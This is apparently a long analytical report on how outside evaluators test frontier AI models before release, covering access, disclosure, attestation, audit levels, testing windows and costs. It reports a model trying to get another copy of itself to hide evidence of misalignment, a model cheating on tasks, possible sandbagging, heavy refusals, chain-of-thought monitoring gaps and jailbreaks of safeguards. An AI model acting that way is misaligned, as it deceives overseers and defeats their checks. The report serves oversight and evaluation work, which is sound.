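To judge Fable properly, evaluators need both versions, Mythos to measure the abilities and Fable to test the safeguards. Anthropic found no progress in tests where nobody tried to get around the safeguards. In a separate bug bounty, outsiders found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test.

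Evaluators also need to know what happens after an attack gets through. Anthropic keeps all traffic from these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. If the evaluators' accounts are exempt from bans, they may find an attack easier than a criminal would. In the GPT-5 tests, for example, the research group FAR.AI got past some of the protections with a technique that OpenAI says would in practice have triggered action against the account.

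### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues divide the information evaluators might need into four kinds, with three levels of disclosure for each. In the table, "dual-use" describes material that has both legitimate and harmful uses.

| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; intended behaviour; subjects of fine-tuning and safety training | Share of dual-use material; estimate of how much got past the filters; how common it is in each language and medium | Full composition in figures; methods of selecting, cleaning and generating data; controlled searches of the data |
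| Deployment configuration | System prompt; tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data sources; settings that control how the model picks its words | Design of the scaffold, including how it filters outside sources |
| Internal results | Statements about internal tests, including conflicting results, dangerous tendencies and elicitation methods | Methods, frequency, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports, red-teaming transcripts, and results of safeguard tests |
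| Safety measures | List of safeguards, known weaknesses and the types of incident the company tracks | Design, thresholds and error rates of filters and monitors | Direct access to the filters; safety training data, including attack prompts; rules on staff access |

**Training data.** If a model fails a question about a virus, evaluators can't tell from its answer whether it never learned the material or is withholding it. If they know the developer removed the material before training, the first explanation is more likely. Knowing what the filters missed also helps them decide what to test. If most of it was in Russian, for example, they would know to test in Russian as well as English. With controlled searches of the data, they could also check whether their test questions had leaked into it.

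**Deployment configuration.** Evaluators who have the system prompt can tell whether a refusal comes from an instruction or from the model's training. Knowing the tools and settings lets them reproduce the system users have. OpenAI ran its main tests of GPT-5's dangerous abilities with the model set to give longer answers than API customers could select, and it warns that this setting can change the scores.

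The scaffold can matter just as much. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long cyber tests when its scaffold used compaction, a way of keeping the important details as a task grows longer. Evaluators who didn't know this could use a simpler scaffold and underestimate the model. OpenAI now asks outsiders who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex. It also recommends that they report which model, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards they tested.

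**Internal results.** Outside evaluators can use a developer's internal results to catch faults in their own setup. If they measure a 20% success rate on a task and know that the developer's team got 60%, they can look for a fault, and they have a good chance of finding it if they also know the developer's methods. Full reports and transcripts also let them check the developer's conclusions. They may discover, for instance, that a reassuring score came from a weak test, or that the company published only the results it got with safeguards on.

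**Safety measures.** Evaluators who know a filter's thresholds and error rates can concentrate their attacks where it is likely to fail. A blocked prompt shows only that the filter worked once. Some safeguards don't affect the model's answers, such as rules on which employees may use a version without protections, so evaluators can learn about them only from the company.

Charnock and colleagues include these kinds of information in their three access levels, but unevenly. AL1, the lowest level, already includes substantial detail about safety measures. AL2 adds nothing about training data, because no frontier company appears to have disclosed more than AL1 requires. Evaluators with AL2 access could therefore fine-tune a model without knowing how much dual-use material was in its training data.

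A company worried about trade secrets could disclose less information and give evaluators deeper access to the model instead. Charnock and colleagues see this as a partial solution, because information and model access reveal different problems. For example, evaluators who could only send prompts would struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), even if they had the full training data.

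### Taking the developer's word

Evaluators can't check some facts about a model and have to accept the developer's attestation, a formal statement that they are true. Attestation places little burden on a company, since it can answer a list of questions without handing over any documents. METR introduced such a list in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.

METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to copy itself and operate outside human control, or to seriously mislead researchers about its abilities. METR's main measurement was GPT-5's time horizon, which it estimated at about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% confidence interval: 65 minutes to 4.5 hours). It considered this level of ability far too low for any of those dangers.

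The measurement is reassuring only if the model was really trying. METR had not taken rigorous precautions against deliberate underperformance, and it accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have faked the result. The account in the GPT-5 system card suggests the following argument for trusting it:

1. To fake the results consistently without getting caught, GPT-5 would have needed to be far more capable than other current models, or able to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning.
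2. An AI monitor reviewed 789 of its attempts at tasks and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance.
3. OpenAI attested that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
4. OpenAI also attested that the measured abilities matched the trend expected from the growth in training compute, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
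5. A sudden jump in the ability to deceive was therefore unlikely, and the measurement was probably close to the truth.

METR could read the model's reasoning, but it had to rely on OpenAI's account of the training. If OpenAI had rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, the model might have learned to leave out anything incriminating, and the monitor's failure to find anything in 789 attempts would have meant little.

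OpenAI also said it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance. If that was wrong, the time horizon METR measured might have reflected the limits of its setup more than those of the model.

METR had some evidence of its own. The model failed at least seven tasks on every attempt, and METR was confident that these failures showed real limits. But that confidence also depended on OpenAI's answers.

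An honest attestation can still be wrong. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of the training process. OpenAI then built a tool to scan its past training runs and found that, in some of them, the AI graders that helped set the model's rewards could read the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* adds that the same mistake affected 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three Anthropic models, including Mythos.

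OpenAI's list of affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking but not the GPT-5 model that METR tested, so the discovery doesn't undermine the 2025 result. But until OpenAI had the scanner, its staff could have signed a false statement about a later model in good faith.

A company that has never looked for a better elicitation technique can truthfully attest that it knows of none. An attestation would be more useful if it stated what the company did to check, such as which training runs it scanned and how. The public can't judge how precise OpenAI's answers were, because their specific wording was among the cuts to METR's report that Sato listed.

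For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found the disclosure reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such obvious misbehaviour would probably notice something worse. But if a later model produces few incidents, it may have become better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR says ordinary pre-release testing can't determine which, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing developers' incidents and training, and whether their internal AI agents could do serious harm without getting caught.

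### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company. They would use secure access to non-public information to verify the company's claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

Their main reason is that evaluators can be right about the part they tested and wrong about the company. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

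- **Portfolio blindness.** Auditors examine the best-known product and miss a riskier one, as evaluators who saw only Fable would miss Mythos.
- **Configuration drift.** The company adds a tool or relaxes a filter, and the findings no longer describe what people are using.
- **Safe parts in an unsafe assembly.** A model refuses a harmful request in a chat but helps to carry it out when a scaffold links many separate actions.
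- **Boundary mismatch.** The company protects its public interface well but stores the weights carelessly, and a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors tested.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models and systems. Records of the company's chip use could reveal a large training run or internal deployment that it had not disclosed. Interviews and decision records could show whether staff followed the company's written release procedure.

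Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Length | Access and methods | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; company statements; some staff interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; wider interviews; repeats of some internal tests | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
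| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect confidential information. They did not expect AAL-3 or AAL-4 before 2027.

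Much of the practical difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 lies in how far auditors rely on attestation. At AAL-1 they largely accept the company's statements, while at AAL-2 they base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence and confirm that the company deployed the model they tested. They could, for example, search a sample of training logs for signs that graders had read the chain of thought, though they would miss this mistake if it occurred only in runs outside the sample.

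One weakness of the scale is that it combines confidence with breadth. Auditors might become very sure of a narrow claim, such as that a filter checks every conversation, without examining the rest of the company. Such a finding does not clearly fit any level, so readers need to know exactly what the auditors concluded as well as the level. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR and Apollo, and so have an interest in demand for them.

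### Trade secrets and staff time

Developers can object that sharing some of this information would let rivals copy their methods for choosing training data or designing a scaffold. Some records are dangerous in themselves, since transcripts of internal tests may contain details about pathogens, and a collection of attack prompts could help criminals. Staff would also have to gather documents and answer questions, possibly in the busy weeks before a launch.

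Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can redact sensitive details that aren't central to the results and share the most hazardous reports only with evaluators who have strong security. Common standards would reduce the time spent negotiating each engagement, and a single liaison could handle requests. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where "clean teams" read confidential information but stay out of decisions where they would have a conflict of interest. Companies could also divide an audit so that no single auditor sees everything. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat a company's unjustified refusal to share information as evidence against it, as financial auditors do.

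These replies are convincing for much of the information in the first two columns of the table. Evaluators need the system prompt, tool list and known incidents to interpret almost any test, and a rival would gain little from them. Filter thresholds are more sensitive because attackers could use them, but a company can show them to evaluators under supervision.

The objection about staff time is also weaker when the documents already exist. OpenAI wrote a more detailed internal report on GPT-5's biological safeguards than the account it published, and its own reviewers used that report to decide the safeguards were sufficient. Sharing it under a confidentiality agreement would take much less work than preparing a new one.

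Disclosing full details of the training data is harder to justify, because the company's methods for choosing it are valuable and easy to remember. Controlled searches are a compromise. An evaluator could ask how many documents describe a particular laboratory technique and receive a number, without seeing the documents or learning how the company chose them. The evaluator would still have to trust that the search covered all the data.

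## Time

Evaluators need time to make use of the access and information they get. Companies often sum up this time in a single figure, such as "two weeks", which could mean any of four things:

- days of access, when evaluators can use the model
- working days of testing, when they are actually testing it
- staff hours, the total human work that goes into the tests
- the decision gap, the time between the final report and the developer's decision to release

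The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio got access on Monday 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings that Friday. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on Tuesday 17 November.

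SecureBio had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, but it had the updated candidates for only about a week. OpenAI then had one full working day to consider the final report before the release, or less if it had already made its decision. The preliminary findings had a better chance of affecting the decision because they arrived 18 days before the release. The dates don't show how many hours SecureBio's staff worked.

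The reported length of an engagement depends on how it is counted. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen notes that OpenAI reported 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, while METR reported three weeks. The figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. For Claude Opus 4.5, CAISI had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of red-teaming, so it may have had access to the model for more than twice as long as it spent attacking it.

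Staff hours vary even more. Ten working days amount to about 80 hours for one person and 800 for a team of ten. More than 70 experts from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, spent several weeks red-teaming GPT-5. UK AISI needed only six hours of expert work to develop its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Skilled testers can sometimes find a failure within hours, but they need much longer to show that failures are rare.

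### Where the time goes

Evaluators first have to adapt their tests, because a new model may be too capable for the old ones. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR couldn't establish a limit. It would have needed to build harder tasks, and it said a more confident assessment would take more time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem has continued since then because these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

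External testers sometimes don't have time to build the right test. Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it wanted to run to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

Testers then need time to get the tests running properly. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's own staff ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because they had trouble moving it to their infrastructure. Outsiders face the same kind of problem with a model they have just received.

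Elicitation takes up more of the testing window. UK AISI gave GPT-5.5 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to break into. A higher limit might have improved the results, but each attempt would have taken longer.

After the runs, someone has to read the transcripts. A team that skipped this step with GPT-5.6 Sol could have missed the model's cheating and published a badly wrong estimate of its time horizon. Refusals can also make results less informative. SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions from one of its agent tests of GPT-5.5 because the model refused so often.

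Finally, evaluators write up the results and the developer reviews the text. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025, shared preliminary findings on 14 November and published on 19 November. Five of those 15 days came after it shared the preliminary findings.

### Illustration 1: what 300 clean runs can exclude

Suppose evaluators run a test n times and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

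(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, meaning runs without a failure, evaluators can exclude failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be anything below that. A 1% failure rate would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Excluding rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs.

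The same arithmetic shows how evaluators can miss a dangerous ability. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed one of UK AISI's cyber ranges, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. If the model's true success rate was 10%, ten attempts would all fail about 35% of the time, and five would all fail about 59% of the time. Evaluators with time for only five attempts would probably have reported that the model couldn't complete the range. They would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

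Evaluators need far fewer runs when a model succeeds consistently. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Twelve successes don't rule out a 20% failure rate, but that hardly matters, because a model that breaks into a well-defended network four times out of five is already dangerous.

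These figures hold only if the runs are independent and represent the situation of interest. If evaluators run one prompt 300 times, they learn about that prompt and very little about a differently worded request. If a fault in the scaffold stops the model from using a tool, it will affect every run, and more runs will only make the wrong answer look more precise.

### Illustration 2: ten tasks in ten days

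Suppose an evaluator has ten tasks, runs each one 20 times, and can run 20 attempts at once. Each attempt takes eight hours.

10 tasks × 20 runs = 200 runs

200 runs ÷ 20 at once = 10 batches

10 batches × 8 hours = 80 hours

One round therefore takes a little over three days, with the computers running day and night. Evaluators will usually need more than one. In the first round they may find broken tasks, in the second they may find that the model does better with another scaffold, and in the third they may get the results they publish. Three rounds take 240 hours, or ten days.

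A window of ten business days that starts on a Monday spans 12 calendar days. The runs alone would take ten of those days and produce 600 transcripts. If a person needs 15 minutes to read each transcript, reading them all would take another 150 hours, or almost a full week for a team of four. An AI monitor could do a first pass, but people would still have to check what it flagged and a sample of what it didn't.

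Running 200 attempts at once would shorten a round to eight hours, if the developer allowed it. Google and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they give external evaluators higher limits than customers get but still cap their use, for example by requests per minute or tokens per day. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 20 simultaneous attempts could use two billion tokens in eight hours. An evaluator with a low daily cap could be unable to finish even with a long access period.

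Evaluators can't do all of the work in parallel. They can't fix a scaffold until they have seen how it fails, and starting more runs at once doesn't shorten an eight-hour run. Runs are also getting longer as models improve. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.5 researched software vulnerabilities for several days at a time.

### METR's ten days with Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic gave METR API access to Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days for a preliminary evaluation, published in September 2026 (METR 2026). METR used five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning with a set of rated arguments.

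METR tried to determine whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not assess the model's alignment or try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model came out on the same day. It concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It also said that external testing had produced consistent findings. That is fair, but a reader could take it as stronger support than METR intended, because METR's evaluation was preliminary and wasn't designed to check a threshold.

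Ten business days can be enough for a useful judgment when the question is narrow, the tasks are ready and the developer supplies other evidence. All three conditions held when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 earlier that month, also with ten business days. METR based its conclusion mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It supplemented this with its own tests, and reused at least two of the tasks for Opus 5.5.

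METR published on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and on Opus 5.5 on 22 September. METR (2026) later disclosed that its observations on a third Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, date from 23 September. METR was almost certainly working on two models at once, so ten days of access to each did not mean that the whole team worked on it for ten days.

### The record of testing windows

The table shows publicly documented testing times for some major releases. The entries for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 come from the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute. The GPT-5.5 entry comes from OpenAI, and the entries from September 2026 onwards come from the evaluators. The rest come from miclchen, who used an AI model to gather the figures and checked some by hand.

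| Date | Model | Tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | More than 50 experts | Recruitment began about seven months before release; length of access unknown |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | External red-teamers | About two and a half months before release, inferred from the start date |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
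| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Longest window over three and up to five weeks |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | Unnamed | Longest window over five weeks |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Several, including METR | Longest window over two and up to three weeks |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo | Under a week |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
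| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Observations date from 47 days before publication; length of access unknown |
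| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | 15 weekdays from first access to final report |

This record is incomplete because many companies have not disclosed how long outside testers had with a model. The Future of Life Institute found no information about external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The missing testing periods could be longer or shorter than those in the table, since companies have a reason to publicise long ones and evaluators who feel rushed have a reason to mention short ones.

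The entries also measure different things, so the table isn't evidence that testing windows have shrunk since 2024. The GPT-4o figure covers a whole programme in which individual testers may have spent only a few hours, while the METR figures cover one team's work. The table does show that specialist evaluators have often had one to three weeks, and occasionally less. The two longest windows for specific models are also among the hardest to assess, because neither Google nor xAI named the testers.

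### The 20-business-day floor

The EU's Code of Practice contains the best-known standard for testing time. As miclchen quotes it, Appendix 3.4 describes "a period of at least 20 business days" (four weeks) as appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

Charnock and colleagues at one point describe this as a requirement, but the word "most" softens it by allowing exceptions, without listing them. A company could argue, perhaps correctly, that a simple automated test of a familiar risk needs only a few days. The sentence also leaves out how many people should do the testing and what should happen if the developer replaces the model halfway through.

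The Code also has broader exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a company doesn't need external evaluators if its model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if the company has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. The second exception could matter a great deal, because few organisations can do this work and they are often busy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay METR's measurements until well after a model's release, or lead METR to skip the model.

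AEF-1, a separate standard for external evaluations, uses the same number but ties it to novelty, describing at least 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems". This distinction is sensible, as METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max illustrates. METR had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create the risks it was studying, so it mainly had to establish that the new model was an incremental improvement. Two weeks was more reasonable for that than for a fresh assessment.

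A developer may not know how novel a model is before testing it. Mythos 5.2 sounds like a minor update, but METR judged it a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. A company that chose a short testing window because of the version number could have given evaluators too little time.

Most of the windows in the table are shorter than 20 business days. Whether GPT-5 met that floor depends on whether it applies to days of access or days of testing. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR kept its access throughout, it had exactly 20 weekdays before release day. But its evaluation took three weeks, and it sent its preliminary results on the 17th weekday.

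In the second illustration, three rounds of runs would leave about two weeks of a 20-day window for building tests and reading transcripts, so the figure looks reasonable for long agent tasks. The case for exactly four weeks is weaker for expert red-teaming of a chatbot's safeguards, where a capable team may find a serious flaw on the first day.

### What longer windows cost

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer testing windows can delay releases, take up the developer's staff time, and leave evaluators with a different version from the one the developer eventually deploys.

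External testing could cause a substantial delay, because developers now release models so often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. If external testing had begun only when the new model was finished and had lasted 20 business days, it would have taken more than a third of those 75 days. Customers would have waited longer for improvements, including any safety fixes, and a rival that skipped the testing could have released first.

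Developers run their own tests before a release, and outsiders can work during the same weeks, so external testing delays the release only if it finishes after everything else. Evaluators can also start on an earlier checkpoint, as GPT-4o's red-teamers did when they began in early March 2024, more than two months before the launch. They can use the early checkpoint to adapt their tasks and fix their scaffolds, then spend the final weeks on the model that the company plans to release.

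The burden on the developer's staff is harder to avoid because it lasts as long as the engagement, and evaluators are short of staff too. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays constant, so a longer window provides more expert hours. But if a small organisation has to cover several models at once, doubling every window could spread the same people across more overlapping engagements, giving each model more days of access without more staff hours.

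Standing access would ease this problem on both sides. Evaluators would keep their accounts and working software between releases and test each new version as it appeared, without having to set everything up again under a deadline. They could also spread their work more evenly through the year. METR has already gone beyond separate pre-release tests in a months-long exercise that led to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But standing access also creates a security risk, because credentials that stay active all year give thieves more time to steal and use them.

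### When the model changes during testing

Checkpoint drift is the difference between the model version that evaluators test and the one that the developer releases. It tends to grow with the time between the two, so early testing and long testing windows can both increase it.

Even a short test can be partly out of date by the time the model is released or the findings are published. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two weeks before the release, and both differed slightly from the deployed model. METR observed an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and published its observations 47 days later. By then it had completed its more detailed assessment at Anthropic, and it referred readers to that assessment for its broader view.

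Safeguards can change faster than the underlying model. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the system-level filters off, and it rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. If SecureBio had stopped after its preliminary findings, its results would have been out of date before the launch.

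Testing an early checkpoint is better for finding problems than for clearing a model for release. If the checkpoint can carry out a serious cyberattack, the developer should assume that the final model can too unless new tests show otherwise. Finding no problems is weaker evidence about the final model, because later training may add a dangerous ability or weaken a safeguard.

To support a claim about the released model, evaluators need to retest the final version. They don't have to repeat every test, but a small retest provides limited evidence by itself. Thirty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%, even if an earlier version passed 300 runs. Evaluators can combine the two sets of results only if they have good reason to think the relevant behaviour hasn't changed. It makes sense to concentrate the retest on recently patched safeguards and abilities that were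 close to a danger threshold.

The developer also has to leave time for problems with the retest. After UK AISI found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external red-teaming campaigns. That is some reassurance, but it doesn't show that the changes would have stopped AISI's attack or a variation on it.

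Testing after release removes the deadline and most of the uncertainty about which version is being tested. SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the deployed GPT-5.5 and report any differences. Testing after release also gives evaluators time for detailed analysis that would not fit into a pre-release window. For example, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out two weeks after the newer model's release, though the tests themselves may have taken place earlier.

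Red-teaming after release comes too late to inform the release decision. If the developer has published the weights, it can't patch the copies people have already downloaded, so the important tests of such a model have to be done before release.

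## Budget and who pays

Longer testing windows help only if someone pays for the people and computing power needed to use them. Evaluators and developers rarely publish the price of an engagement, so outsiders have to estimate it from its component costs and from the budgets of the organisations that do the testing.

### What an engagement costs

Researchers are likely to be the largest cost. METR says on its *Careers* page that it offers base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says it needs people who might otherwise work for the companies because its staff have to judge increasingly complex safety arguments. She says fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree.

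Many tests also need outside specialists. In 2024 Apollo Research told NIST, the American standards agency, that a team without subject expertise risks running the wrong experiments or misreading the results. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues write in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024) that developers may have to pay more for people with rare knowledge of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

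Human comparison groups show how hard a task is, or how much a model helps the people who use it. METR has contractors do the tasks in its time-horizon tests. It also runs randomised trials of whether AI speeds up software work. According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), the latest trial had around 40 developers, up from 16 in the original.

Model usage can be very expensive. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 an attacker stole a key to its account for public models and used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens that heavy traffic and error messages seem normal.

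After this theft and a second attack in May, METR hired a security lead and bought more help from its security consultants. Secrecy also takes up staff time. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. They may therefore be unable to ask for help from a colleague who could fix a problem quickly.

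Legal work comes before any testing. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure and negotiate its agreements for a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The developer's staff also have to set up access, answer questions and check drafts. In its report on the assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks employees at each company for their "substantial effort". Developers pay for this staff time even when the evaluator charges nothing.

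### Published budgets

AISI has much more money than the non-profit evaluators. In October 2025 the British science department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to maintain its current operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million on 24 October 2026 ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), equal to two years' funding at £60 million. AISI also does research and develops technical standards, so dividing its budget by the number of models it tests would overstate the cost of an engagement.

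In late 2025 METR set a fundraising goal for 2026, saying that each of its three main workstreams could use about $5 million. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, lists its grants on its *Funders* page. In July 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for computing, as much as the thief who stole METR's key used in three weeks. That October it gave Epoch $22.7 million in general support.

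The French computer science institute Inria has launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026).

### Worked comparison: ten days or four months

Four people working for ten business days provide 40 person-days, or about two person-months. Six people working for four months provide 24 person-months, 12 times as much. The following prices are assumptions for illustration:

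- A researcher costs $30,000 a month, including salary, taxes, benefits and office costs.
- Each attempt at a task uses 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set in some of its cyber tests. At an average of $2 per million tokens, that costs $200.
- Specialists cost $1,000 a day, and contractors for human comparisons cost $100 an hour.

| Cost | Four people, ten business days | Six people, four months |
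|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2 person-months: $60,000 | 24 person-months: $720,000 |
| Model usage | 200 attempts: $40,000 | 3,000 attempts: $600,000 |
| Specialists | 5 days: $5,000 | 100 days: $100,000 |
| Human comparisons | None | 20 new tasks, three people each, 40 hours per person: $240,000 |
| Security and legal work | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$115,000** | **$1,760,000** |

The smaller budget would let the team run ten existing tasks 20 times each, read the transcripts and spend a few days attacking the safeguards. This can be enough to find serious flaws. In March 2026, for example, METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. At the assumed rate, those three weeks would cost $22,500.

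But if the model turned out to be too capable for the existing tasks, the smaller team couldn't afford to build harder ones and pay people to attempt them. It also couldn't afford to repeat the full set of tests after the developer changed the model.

The larger team could build 20 new tasks, add them to 30 existing ones, and run all 50 tasks 20 times in each of three rounds. It would also have time for fine-tuning experiments, if the developer allowed them, and for a retest of the final version. Four months is longer than the gap between some recent releases, so the team would have to do much of this work before the model was finished. It could spread the cost over later models by reusing the new tasks and human results until the tasks became too easy.

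These totals depend heavily on the price of tokens. At $10 per million tokens, model usage would cost $200,000 in the smaller engagement and $3 million in the larger one. In each engagement, that would be more than all other costs combined.

### Why longer tasks cost more

Most of the tasks behind METR's original time-horizon estimates took human contractors eight hours or less. Many of those tasks have since become too easy for models. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says that when progress is easy to verify, agents can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks.

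If evaluators pay three contractors $100 an hour each to do every task, an eight-hour task costs $2,400 and a 200-hour task costs $60,000. The $240,000 for human comparisons in the larger budget would cover 100 of the shorter tasks but only four of the longer ones. Evaluators would learn little about how the model does on other long projects by running it more often on those four tasks.

Longer tasks also cost more per attempt, because the model uses more tokens and leaves a longer transcript to read. A fault near the end can waste the whole run, and a completed run still provides only one success or failure. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Those attempts cost $5,800 at $200 each, or $58,000 if a longer task uses ten times as many tokens.

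Evaluators can save money by asking experts to estimate how long a task would take instead of paying people to do it, though the estimates may be wrong. They can also record how far the model gets in each run. In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network, a run that stops at step 25 is more informative than one that stops at step 2, even though both fail.

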